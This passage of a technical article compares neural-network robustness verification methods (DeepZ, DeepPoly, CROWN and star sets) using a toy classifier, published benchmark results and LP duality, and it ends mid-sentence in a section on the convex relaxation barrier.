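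The two methods differ in how they resolve ties. CROWN uses the line z when u = −l. In the toy classifier this gives h3 ≥ x1 and h4 ≥ −x1, so that

m ≥ 1 − 2δ − x1 + ½x1 − x1 = 1 − 2δ − 1.5x1 ≥ 1 − 3.5δ.

The certified radius is then 2/7, or about 0.286, which is smaller than DeepZ's. All four neurons are at the tie, where DeepZ's parallelogram and both of DeepPoly's candidate regions have the same area. Even so, DeepZ gives the bound 1 − 3.25δ, while DeepPoly's two candidates give 1 − 3δ and 1 − 3.5δ. This difference matters little in practice because exact ties should be very rare in trained networks, whose weights and biases are long decimals.

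CROWN's basic test also compares separate bounds on the two scores. Zhang and colleagues add in a footnote that bounding the difference between the scores improves the result.

The CROWN experiments compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, whose bounds are identical to DeepZ's, on 100 test images per network. They measured each image's certified radius against one randomly chosen rival class. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average radius rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN, a gain of 21%. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, it rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, or 26%. CROWN took about twice as long as Fast-Lin, at 3.6 seconds against 1.5 on the MNIST network and 16.7 against 9.0 on the CIFAR-10 network.

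### DeepPoly against DeepZ

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ by the share of correctly classified images certified at a fixed δ, the same measure as in the 2018 evaluation. DeepPoly had a clear advantage on fully connected networks.

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | δ | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepPoly's largest speed-up over DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | 4× |
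| MNIST | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | 2.5× |
| CIFAR-10 | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% | 7× |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% | 5× |
| CIFAR-10 | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | 4.5× |

DeepPoly certified at least 20 percentage points more on each of these networks and was also faster. This is partly because its gains build up through the layers. With a tighter interval in one layer, DeepPoly can prove that a neuron in the next is always on or always off, and it then handles that neuron exactly. On the two MNIST networks where Singh and colleagues counted unstable neurons, DeepPoly left fewer than DeepZ at every δ.

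The gap was larger still on two MNIST networks that use smooth S-shaped activation functions instead of the ReLU. DeepPoly also bounds these functions with one lower and one upper line. On the sigmoid network, DeepPoly certified 80% of images at δ = 0.03 and DeepZ certified 23%. On the tanh network, at δ = 0.015, DeepPoly certified 94% and DeepZ certified 1%.

On the large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, the two methods were much closer.

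| Dataset | Hidden neurons | δ | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

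Training probably explains much of the difference between the two tables because, as Müller and colleagues note, networks trained to be provably robust have relatively few unstable neurons. A larger δ makes more neurons unstable, which is consistent with DeepPoly's lead appearing at 0.3 on MNIST and growing from two points to seven on CIFAR-10. At δ = 0.1, both methods certify almost every image, so their results can differ only slightly.

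Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly as always more precise than its competitors on their benchmarks, but their results include exceptions. DeepZ's lead at δ = 0.2, 79% against 78%, is about one image. DeepZ was also slightly ahead for δ up to 0.10 on a smaller MNIST convolutional network trained with DiffAI, although at δ = 0.12 DeepPoly certified 70% and DeepZ 53%.

DeepPoly was slower than DeepZ on all the convolutional networks, taking three to ten times as long on those in the table. Most weights in a convolutional layer are zero, and Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepZ's better use of those zeros. The times reflect the 2019 software as well as the method. Müller and colleagues later wrote a version for graphics processors that was at least 190 times faster than the 2019 program and equally precise.

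## Computing a bound with star sets

Star sets keep both lower lines of an unstable ReLU, whereas DeepPoly uses only one. Each unstable output stays in the problem as a variable with its own linear constraints, and a linear program finds the worst case over all the variables together.

### What a star set contains

A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v1 to vm, and linear constraints on the numbers that multiply the basis vectors. It is the set of all points

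x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, with Cα ≤ d.

The star's variables are α1 to αm. Each row of the matrix C, with the matching entry of d, defines one linear constraint on them.

A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints are −1 ≤ αi ≤ 1, so each variable can vary independently of the others. Star sets also allow constraints that link variables, such as α1 + α2 ≤ 1, and can therefore have shapes that are not symmetric about a centre, such as triangles. Every bounded convex polyhedron (a bounded region with flat sides and no dents) is a star set, with the origin as centre, the unit vectors as basis, and the region's own inequalities as constraints.

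*Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Masara, 2023) gives an example of a star with centre (1, −1), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, −2), and constraints −2 ≤ α1 ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1. The first coordinate is 1 + α1, which ranges from −1 to 4, and the second is −1 − 2α2, which ranges from −3 to 1, so the star is a rectangle.

For an MNIST image, the centre is the original image, and each of the 784 basis vectors has a 1 at one pixel and zeros elsewhere. The variable αi is then the change to pixel i, and the constraints −δ ≤ αi ≤ δ take up 1,568 rows of C.

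Bounding a coordinate takes more computation in a star set than in a zonotope. Coordinate i equals ci + ri·α, where the row ri contains the i-th entries of all the basis vectors. Its lower bound is ci plus the minimum of ri·α under the constraints, which is found by solving a linear program (LP). The upper bound requires a second LP. A sum of absolute values, as in a zonotope, would still give valid bounds if each variable had its own range, but it would ignore every constraint that links variables.

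### Affine maps and cuts

For a point x of the star, a layer's affine step gives

Ax + b = (Ac + b) + α1·Av1 + … + αm·Avm.

The result is another star, with centre Ac + b and basis vectors Av1 to Avm. The constraints do not change, because the variables are the same. The step is exact, as it is for zonotopes.

The other operation is a cut with a half-space, which keeps only the points on one side of a flat boundary, h·x ≤ g. Inserting the formula for x gives

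(h·v1)α1 + … + (h·vm)αm ≤ g − h·c.

Intersecting a star set with a half-space adds one linear constraint on the variables and leaves the centre and basis unchanged. This step is exact. Zonotopes have no equivalent step, because the intersection of a zonotope with a half-space is usually not a zonotope.

Masara's rectangle shows both operations. Turning it by 45 degrees and shifting it by −0.5 in each direction moves the centre to about (0.91, −0.5) and the basis vectors to (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, −1.41). The ranges of α1 and α2 are still [−2, 3] and [−1, 1]. Cutting the turned rectangle with x1 + x2 ≤ 3 then adds the constraint 1.41α1 ≤ 2.59, which lowers the upper limit on α1 from 3 to about 1.83 and changes nothing else.

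Verifiers that store the same sets as ordinary polyhedra are slow at one of these steps. If the polyhedron is stored as a list of inequalities, a cut is trivial, but Masara points out that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for applying an affine map to the list. If it is stored as a list of corners, the affine map is easy, but the box around an MNIST image has 2^784 corners. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) name slow affine maps and the conversion between the two descriptions as the main limits on the polyhedron method in *NNV*, a paper on the verification tool that implements star sets.

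### The exact method

After the affine step, the exact method of Tran and colleagues processes the layer's neurons one at a time. It leaves the star unchanged if a neuron is always on. If a neuron is always off, the method sets that neuron's coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.

At an unstable neuron, the method splits the star into two copies, restricts one to x ≥ 0 and the other to x ≤ 0, and sets the coordinate to zero in the negative copy. Both copies are stars, and their union is exactly the set of values that the ReLU can produce. The method then applies the next neuron to both.

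Tran and colleagues illustrate this with a square whose two coordinates run from −1 to 1. The first neuron leaves the right half of the square unchanged and flattens the left half onto the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). The second neuron splits each of these in two, giving four stars: the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), two of its edges, and the corner (0, 0).

There can be up to 2^N final stars, but each stays manageable because a split adds one constraint and no variables. For an MNIST classifier with 1,000 hidden neurons and one rival class to check, each final star gives an LP with 784 variables and at most 2,569 constraints. Each LP is easy to solve, but there may be 2^1000 of them.

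In practice the number of stars is usually far lower, because many neurons are stable and many combinations of cuts leave an empty star. On one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 hidden neurons, Tran and colleagues got 421 stars. Those networks have only five inputs, however, and a box around an image can be cut in many more directions. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) treats the procedure as path enumeration, since each star follows one on/off pattern through the network.

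The exact method also finds every adversarial example in the input set. The variables α1 to αm keep the same meaning from the first layer to the last, so the constraints on a final star also apply to the input. If a final star overlaps the forbidden outputs, its constraints and those of the overlap together describe exactly the inputs that cause the failure. In the aircraft example, 60 of the 421 stars reached the forbidden region, and computing the full set of failing inputs took about a second.

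After the splits, the toy classifier has one star for each of the six regions in the table of its exact solution. The smallest margin over the six is 1 − 1.5δ, so the exact method recovers the true radius of 2/3.

### Keeping a single star

The over-approximate method never splits. It processes a layer as follows.

1. Multiply the star by A and add b.
2. For each neuron, with input x, find l and u by solving two LPs over the star's constraints.
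3. If l ≥ 0, leave the neuron's coordinate as it is. If u ≤ 0, set it to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.
4. If l < 0 < u, add a new variable y to the star, with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).
5. For the same unstable neuron, set the coordinate to zero in the centre and in the old basis vectors. Then add a new basis vector with a 1 at this coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and let y multiply it.

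After the last step, the neuron's output is y. The constraints still connect y to the pixels, because x is a formula in the older variables. The variable y stands for the whole output, unlike DeepZ's new noise symbol, which stands for the error around a line.

The method is sound because the true output, max(0, x), satisfies all three constraints for every x between l and u. The constraints form a triangle around the ReLU. DeepPoly drops one of the two lower edges, which makes the region larger. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extends the method to other functions made of straight pieces. For the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small γ instead of replacing them with zero, the constraint y ≥ 0 becomes y ≥ γx and the chord starts at (l, γl).

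Each unstable neuron adds one variable and three constraints. If the input star has m0 variables and n0 constraints, the final star of a network with N hidden neurons has at most

- m0 + N variables
- n0 + 3N constraints.

For the MNIST classifier with 1,000 hidden neurons, the approximate method produces one star with at most 1,784 variables and 4,568 constraints, while the exact method can produce up to 2^1000 stars. The LP implicitly covers every combination of lower lines, which DeepPoly would have to write out individually.

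Solving the LPs takes most of the computation. A neuron may need two LPs, and they grow with depth because they include the triangle constraints from all earlier layers. Implementations avoid many LPs by first computing quick estimates, which can prove a neuron stable without them.

At the output, each margin is an affine function of the star's variables, and the method minimises it with an LP. The search for the certified radius is the same as for DeepZ.

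### The third constraint in the star's own variables

An implementation has to write the three constraints in the form Cα ≤ d, with y as an additional variable. For neuron i the input is x = ci + ri·α, so the two lower lines become

−y ≤ 0

ri·α − y ≤ −ci.

For the chord, inserting x gives

y ≤ u(ci + ri·α − l)/(u − l),

and moving the terms with variables to the left gives

y − [u/(u − l)]·ri·α ≤ u(ci − l)/(u − l).

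The 2019 algorithm by Tran and colleagues has the same left-hand side but has ul(1 − ci)/(u − l) on the right. Their preprint, which includes the proofs, has the same line. When ci = 0, for example, the derived right-hand side is positive and the published one is negative.

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) includes an example that can be used to check the derived formula. A pixel has value −1 + α, where α lies between −2 and 2, so ci = −1, l = −3 and u = 1. The derived right-hand side is 1·(−1 + 3)/4 = 0.5, which matches the paper's constraint, y ≤ 0.5 + 0.25α. The formula printed in 2019 would give −1.5, so the constraint would be y ≤ −1.5 + 0.25α, and y would be at most −1.

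No y can satisfy both that and y ≥ 0, so the star would be empty. This error is dangerous because an empty star contains no forbidden output, so a verifier that implemented the line as printed could certify that a label stays the same when it actually changes. The mistake looks like a misprint in the listing only. The rule that Tran and colleagues state in their text is correct, and Masara's version for the leaky ReLU reduces to the derived formula when γ = 0.

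### Star sets for images

A convolutional network works on images with a height, a width and several channels, and the ImageStar keeps this layout. Its centre, called the anchor image, and its basis vectors, called generator images, are all images of the same size. The variables and constraints work as before. A program can then apply the network's convolution directly to these images without building the large matrix that represents it.

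Tran and colleagues use a 4 × 4 grey image in which a disturbance between −2 and 2 affects only the second pixel of the top row. The ImageStar has one generator, with a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere, and one variable α in [−2, 2]. Perturbing every pixel independently would need 16 generators. Other input sets need very few, even for large images. For example, the straight line between a photograph and an adversarial version needs only one generator, the difference between the two images.

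Four kinds of layer are exact.

- **Convolution.** The method convolves the anchor image with the filter and adds the bias, and it convolves each generator without the bias. Convolving a weighted sum of images gives the weighted sum of the convolved images, and the bias enters only once.
- **Average pooling.** This layer replaces each small block of pixels with its mean, so the method averages the anchor and every generator.
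- **Fully connected layers.** The method flattens the images into vectors and applies the ordinary affine step.
- **Batch normalisation.** This layer rescales each channel. After training, the mean and variance that it uses are fixed numbers, so it is an affine map too.

In the example, Tran and colleagues apply a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1 and 1 in the top row and −1 and 0 in the bottom row. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so the output is a 2 × 2 image. Only the top-left output depends on the disturbed pixel, which the filter multiplies by 1, so the new generator has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Average pooling over the same blocks gives a top-left output of 2.25 + 0.25α, the mean of 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0.

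Max pooling outputs the largest value in each block and is not affine. In the top-left block, 4 + α is never below 2, so the pixels with values 2 and 0 cannot exceed it. The maximum is 4 + α when α is above −1 and 3 when α is below −1. The exact method splits the ImageStar into two at α = −1 and continues with both.

The number of pieces can grow even faster than for the ReLU, because a block may have more than two candidates. If 2 × 2 pooling reduces a 28 × 28 image to 14 × 14, each of the 196 outputs may have four candidates. A single channel can therefore produce up to 4^196 ImageStars, or about 10^118.

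The over-approximate method adds one variable β for the block, with the constraints

β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

The variable is at least as large as each candidate and no larger than the highest value any pixel in the block can reach, which is 6 at α = 2. In general, the published algorithm adds one lower constraint per pixel and one upper constraint per block, so a 2 × 2 block adds up to five constraints.

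The constant upper limit is much coarser than the chord used in the ReLU step. At α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but β may be as high as 6. The line from (−2, 3) to (2, 6), β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α, would also be sound here and would reduce the area of the relaxation from 7.5 to 1.5. A network with max pooling therefore loses precision in a way that a network with only ReLUs and average pooling does not.

Finding the candidates also requires solving LPs. Tran and colleagues estimate that computing exact ranges for all the values in a 224 × 224 layer with 32 channels would take about ten hours, at 0.01 seconds per LP. Their method first uses rough ranges, computed from the ranges of the variables alone, to eliminate most pixels, then solves LPs only for the rest.

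ReLU layers work as they do in an ordinary network, with each value in each channel treated as a neuron. Each unstable value adds a generator image the size of the whole layer, so memory becomes a concern on large images. Tran, Choi and colleagues introduce a sparse form of the ImageStar in *StarV* to reduce memory use.

### The toy classifier with star sets

The input star of the toy classifier has centre (0, 0), two unit vectors as its basis, and variables x1 and x2 between −δ and δ. The LPs for l and u can be solved by inspection and give ±2δ for h1 and h2 and ±δ for h3 and h4, as in the other methods. All four neurons are unstable, so the star gains four variables, y1 to y4.

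| Neuron | Lower lines | Chord |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1 + x2 | y1 ≤ ½(x1 + x2) + δ |
| h2 | y2 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ x1 − x2 | y2 ≤ ½(x1 − x2) + δ |
| h3 | y3 ≥ 0, y3 ≥ x1 | y3 ≤ ½x1 + ½δ |
| h4 | y4 ≥ 0, y4 ≥ −x1 | y4 ≤ −½x1 + ½δ |

The star now has six variables and 16 constraints, four of which come from the input box. The last step is to minimise

m = 1 − y1 − y2 + ½y3 + y4

over all of them. A solver would do this numerically, but here a short argument is enough. Adding the two chords gives y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 2δ. Together with y3 ≥ x1 and y4 ≥ 0, this means that every point of the star satisfies

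m ≥ 1 − 2δ − x1 + ½x1 = 1 − 2δ − ½x1 ≥ 1 − 2.5δ.

The point x1 = δ, x2 = 0, y1 = y2 = 1.5δ, y3 = δ, y4 = 0 is also in the star and reaches this value, so the LP returns exactly 1 − 2.5δ. This is positive for δ < 2/5, which gives a certified radius of 2/5, compared with 1/3 for DeepPoly and 4/13 for DeepZ. The true radius is 2/3.

The argument uses the line y = x for h3 and y = 0 for h4. DeepPoly's rule gives y = 0 for both neurons and CROWN's gives y = x for both, because each rule depends only on l and u, which are the same for the two neurons. The LP includes both lines for each neuron, and its minimum depends on how the neurons enter the margin.

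At the worst point, h3 and h4 have their true values, δ and 0. The only remaining error comes from the chords on h1 and h2, each of which adds 0.5δ, as it does in DeepZ and DeepPoly.

For δ between 0.4 and 2/3, the label is safe but the method cannot prove it. At δ = 0.5, the LP gives a minimum margin of −0.25, at x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0 and y1 = y2 = 0.75. Running the network on that input gives h1 = h2 = 0.5 and a margin of +0.25, so the input is not an adversarial example. When an over-approximate star fails to prove safety, NNV runs the network on sample inputs to look for a real counterexample and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

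If a neuron in a second hidden layer received h1 + h2, the LP over the star would reuse the same constraints and give this sum a range of 0 to 3δ. The neuron would therefore always be on and need no new variable. DeepPoly's lower line of 0 for h1 and h2 also shows that the neuron is always on. DeepZ's affine forms allow the sum to fall to −δ, so DeepZ would treat the neuron as unstable and add another approximation error.

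## Which bound is tighter, and why

On the toy classifier, star sets certified a radius of 2/5, DeepPoly 1/3 and DeepZ 4/13. Star sets are at least as tight as the other two on every ReLU network if their pre-activation bounds come from linear programs. Neither DeepZ nor DeepPoly is always tighter than the other, and a small change to the toy margin makes DeepZ the tighter of the two.

### The area around one neuron

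The simplest comparison takes one unstable neuron and measures the region that each method draws around its ReLU.

| Method | Area | l = −1, u = 3 | l = −2, u = 2 | l = −0.1, u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | −lu | 3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| DeepPoly | ½·min(u, −l)·(u − l) | 2 | 4 | 0.155 |
| Star set | −½lu | 1.5 | 2 | 0.15 |

The triangle always has half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram. DeepPoly's region approaches the triangle when the interval lies almost entirely on one side of zero.

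*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, attributes tightness to how little extra volume a relaxation adds. Area is a reasonable first guide, but a smaller region guarantees a tighter bound only if it lies inside the larger one. The triangle lies inside both DeepZ's region and DeepPoly's, but neither of those contains the other. With l = −1 and u = 3, DeepPoly allows outputs as low as −1 at input −1, while DeepZ allows them only down to −0.75. At input 3, DeepPoly allows only the correct output of 3, while DeepZ allows anything from 2.25 to 3.

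### Why the star bound is never looser

Tran and colleagues argued that the star's bounds are tighter by comparing the regions around a single ReLU. The argument extends to a whole network by induction over the layers. The inductive claim is that the star's interval [l, u] for each hidden neuron lies inside the interval [L, U] that DeepZ or DeepPoly computes for the same neuron.

In the first hidden layer, the intervals are equal. All the methods start from the same box, and the affine step is exact.

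Now suppose the claim holds for every neuron up to some layer. Let z be the input of one of these neurons and y its output.

- **Lower line.** The star requires y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Multiplying the first inequality by 1 − α and the second by α, then adding them, gives y ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1. DeepPoly uses α = 0 or α = 1, and DeepZ uses α = U/(U − L), so the star's constraints imply both of their lower lines.
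- **Chord.** The ReLU is convex, so its chord over a shorter interval lies on or below its chord over a longer one. At z = 0, for example, the chord over [−1, 1] has height ½ and the chord over [−2, 2] has height 1. The star's upper line therefore implies the other method's upper line.
- **Stable neurons.** The star may show that a neuron is stable when the other method cannot. It then uses the exact output, which satisfies any sound pair of lines.

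Every point of the star therefore satisfies all the inequalities that the other method uses. The input of a neuron in the next layer is a linear function of the variables in these inequalities, and the star's LP finds the exact minimum of that function over the star. The other method computes a lower bound over a set that contains the star, so its lower bound cannot be higher. The same reasoning applies to the maximum, so the star's bounds for the next layer are at least as tight. It also applies to the margins at the output, so the star certifies every δ that DeepZ or DeepPoly certifies.

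The argument does not depend on how a method picks its slope, so it also covers CROWN.

### When the proof fails

The induction works only if the star's bounds l and u are at least as tight as the other method's. Computing them with LPs over the star guarantees this, but faster estimates may be too loose.

Suppose δ = 1, and add a second-layer neuron g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3) to the toy classifier, with the margin ½ − g. The true sum h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, so g is always 0 and the label is safe. DeepPoly's upper bound on the sum is 3, which is enough to prove that g is always 0 and gives the correct margin of ½.

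A star that estimates ranges from each variable separately adds the upper limits of h1 and h2, which are both 2, and gets a range of −3 to 1 for the input of g. It therefore treats g as unstable and uses the chord g ≤ ¼(h1 + h2). The constraints in the final LP imply that h1 + h2 ≤ 3, but they still allow g to reach ¾ and the margin to fall to −¼. DeepPoly certifies the label and the star does not, even though the star uses a triangle to bound each neuron.

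Quick estimates of l and u reduce precision only when they leave a neuron unstable with an interval that is too wide. If they prove the neuron stable, the star treats it exactly. A verifier can also take l and u from DeepPoly and solve LPs only for the margins. Its triangle relaxations then lie inside DeepPoly's regions, so the final bound is at least as tight as DeepPoly's.

The proof also covers only ReLU and affine layers. For max pooling, ImageStar uses a constant upper bound, which is not the tightest convex relaxation, so containment does not follow.

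### DeepZ and DeepPoly have no fixed order

Change the toy margin to

m = 1 − h1 − h2 + h3.

The chords give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2δ, as before. If a method uses the lower line h3 ≥ αx1, then

m ≥ 1 − 2δ − (1 − α)x1 ≥ 1 − (3 − α)δ,

and the certified radius is 1/(3 − α). DeepPoly uses α = 0, DeepZ uses ½ and CROWN, which breaks the tie the other way, uses 1. The star's LP returns 1 − 2δ, which it reaches at x1 = δ. The true minimum is 1 − δ.

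| Method | Radius for m = 1 − h1 − h2 + ½h3 + h4 | Radius for m = 1 − h1 − h2 + h3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 4/13 ≈ 0.308 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| DeepPoly | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| CROWN | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Star set | 2/5 = 0.4 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Exact | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 1 |

DeepZ's bound is now tighter than DeepPoly's because h3 matters more and the worst case occurs at x1 = δ, where h3 is active. DeepPoly's line 0 gives h3 no value there, while DeepZ's line gives it half its true value. In the original margin, DeepPoly's bound was tighter because the line 0 was exact for h4, which outweighed the loss on h3.

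The result does not depend on the tie at l = −u. Let h3 = ReLU(x1 − 0.01) and δ = 0.35. DeepPoly's region for h3 then has area 0.119, which is smaller than DeepZ's 0.122. But DeepPoly's worst-case margin is −0.05 and DeepZ's is about 0.115, so only DeepZ certifies the label.

The difference between area and tightness can be much larger for smooth activation functions. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons, whose inputs each range from −2 to 2. They bound each sigmoid in two ways, each using a pair of parallel lines.

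| Slope of the lines | Vertical gap between them | Range of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.204 | 0.055 | −0.079 to 6.073 |
| 0.104 | 0.341 | 0.177 to 5.817 |

The wider pair of lines encloses about six times the area of the narrower pair, but only the wider pair certifies the label. The wider pair's lines are flatter, so the margin's bound varies less with the inputs, and here this more than makes up for the wider gap. The same paper compares three verifiers for such networks. VeriNet had the largest average certified radius on 13 of 20 networks, and DeepCert had the largest on the other seven.

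Singh and colleagues measured an advantage for DeepPoly on most of their networks, but the toy margin above shows that DeepPoly does not have this advantage on every network.

### When the difference vanishes

All three methods use the chord as the upper bound on an unstable ReLU, so they lose the same amount of precision at a neuron with a negative weight in the margin. They differ only at unstable neurons that need a lower bound.

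For the margin 1 − h1 − h2, for example, all three methods give a lower bound of 1 − 3δ and a certified radius of 1/3, while the true radius is 1/2. The star's second lower line makes no difference because h1 and h2 are subtracted, so the bound depends only on their upper lines.

In a network with one hidden layer, all three methods compute the same l and u, so the signs of the weights in the margin determine which bound is tighter. In deeper networks, the methods also use lower lines to compute l and u for later neurons. A neuron's l depends on the lower lines of its positively weighted inputs, and its u depends on the lower lines of its negatively weighted inputs. The methods can therefore compute different values of l and u even if the margin itself uses only chords.

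The bounds differ less when fewer neurons are unstable, as with small perturbations and networks trained for certifiability. DeepPoly also comes close to the star when the input intervals of most unstable neurons lie almost entirely on one side of zero, because its region for each of those neurons is nearly the star's triangle.

### DeepPoly's bound as a dual solution

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes fast methods such as DeepPoly as versions of the triangle LP that drop some of its inequalities. LP duality shows exactly how dropping them loosens the bound.

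One can prove a lower bound on the margin by multiplying each constraint by a non-negative number and adding the results, with the multipliers chosen so that the sum has the form "margin ≥ c". The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the largest c. For a feasible LP with a finite minimum, the largest c equals that minimum.

For the original toy margin, m = 1 − h1 − h2 + ½h3 + h4, the methods use the following multipliers.

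| Constraint | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Best (star set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chord on h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chord on h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 ≥ 0 | ¼ | ½ | 0 |
| h3 ≥ x1 | ¼ | 0 | ½ |
| h4 ≥ 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| h4 ≥ −x1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| x1 ≤ δ | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bound on m | 1 − 3.25δ | 1 − 3δ | 1 − 2.5δ |

The two multipliers for h3 always add up to its weight in the margin, ½, and the two for h4 add up to 1. Choosing a lower line with slope α means putting a fraction α of the weight on y ≥ z and the rest on y ≥ 0. DeepPoly puts all the weight on whichever constraint gives the relaxation the smaller area. DeepZ splits the weight between y ≥ z and y ≥ 0 in the ratio u to −l. The LP solver chooses all the multipliers together, taking the margin into account.

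DeepPoly's bound is the value of one feasible dual solution of the triangle LP with the same pre-activation bounds l and u. It cannot exceed the LP's optimum, and it equals the optimum only when DeepPoly's rule picks the best multipliers. Salman and colleagues derive back-substitution from the dual by setting the multipliers layer by layer, from output to input, with a closed formula. With CROWN's choice of slopes, the formula gives CROWN's bound.

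Multipliers also make a proof easy to check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives a small example with one neuron, y = ReLU(x − ¾), where x lies between 0 and 1. Its pre-activation value s = x − ¾ has l = −¾ and u = ¼. The chord is y − ¼s ≤ 3/16, and the other two constraints are s − x ≤ −¾ and x ≤ 1. With the multipliers 1, ¼ and ¼, the sum is

y ≤ 3/16 − 3/16 + ¼ = ¼.

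A checker can confirm the bound using only the three fractions and some addition, without relying on the program that found the fractions.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues placed DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and several related methods in one framework. In each method, a convex function bounds the activation from below and a concave function bounds it from above. The tightest such pair for a single ReLU is the triangle, which Rüdiger Ehlers proposed in 2017. No method in the framework can therefore give a tighter bound than the triangle LP with the tightest neuron input bounds, l and u, that the framework allows. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. The over-approximate star method reaches it when it solves LPs for every neuron.

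Some verifiers leave the ReLU equations exact and attach multipliers to them instead of relaxing the ReLU first. Salman and colleagues also proved that, for ReLU and most other common activations, the best bound from this approach is the same as that of the optimal relaxation.

Salman and colleagues then measured how much the barrier matters in practice. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines and involved around 100 million LPs. LP-ALL solves LPs for the bounds of every hidden neuron and for every margin, so it is equivalent to the over-approximate star. LP-GREEDY gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin and therefore as DeepZ. They did not run DeepPoly.

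In one experiment, they bounded the robust error, which is the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies somewhere in the box. For comparison, they used an exact method based on mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU's on/off state as a 0-or-1 variable. They gave it an hour per image and it did not always finish, so some exact results are ranges whose upper end counts every undecided image as an error. All the networks below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

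| Training | δ | Exact method | Star (LP-ALL) | DeepZ (LP-GREEDY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For certifiability | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| For certifiability | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

On the adversarially trained network at δ = 0.1, DeepZ fails to certify at least 37% of the test images even though the exact method proved them safe. The star reduces this to 27%. On the network trained for certifiability at δ = 0.3, the star is within half a percentage point of the exact result, but that network is of little use because it misclassifies 39% of unaltered images.

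A further experiment searched for certified radii on ten images from each dataset. It included an intermediate method, LP-LAST, which keeps the quickly computed pre-activation bounds and solves LPs only for the margins. The last column shows the smallest perturbation found by projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the margin.

| Network | Training | DeepZ | LPs for margins only | Star | Attack |
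|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Normal | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
| MNIST, nine layers of 500 | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.129 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | For certifiability | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Normal | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 |

Across the trained networks, the star's average radius was 5% to 43% larger than DeepZ's on MNIST and 8% to 22% larger on CIFAR-10. The lowest figures are uncertain because the search for the star's radius used a tolerance of 5% of DeepZ's radius. The comparison with DeepPoly would probably be closer, since DeepPoly usually gives tighter bounds than DeepZ.

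On the nine-layer network, solving LPs only for the margins gives about a sixth of the star set's gain over DeepZ. The rest comes from tighter bounds l and u in the hidden layers, which shrink the triangle relaxations and slow the buildup of error. On deep networks, the triangle relaxation therefore loses most of its benefit without tight intervals.

Salman and colleagues concluded that the improvement is too small to close the gap between the certified radii and the perturbations found by the attack, which were 1.5 to 5 times larger on normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks. This ratio may overstate the looseness of the relaxation, because the attack gives only an upper bound on the true radius. The robust-error experiment avoids this problem and shows that much of the gap is real.

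### Later results on the limits

Since 2019, researchers have studied whether the barrier comes from particular trained networks or from the relaxation itself. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, considered the maximum of two numbers, which a network can compute with one ReLU as

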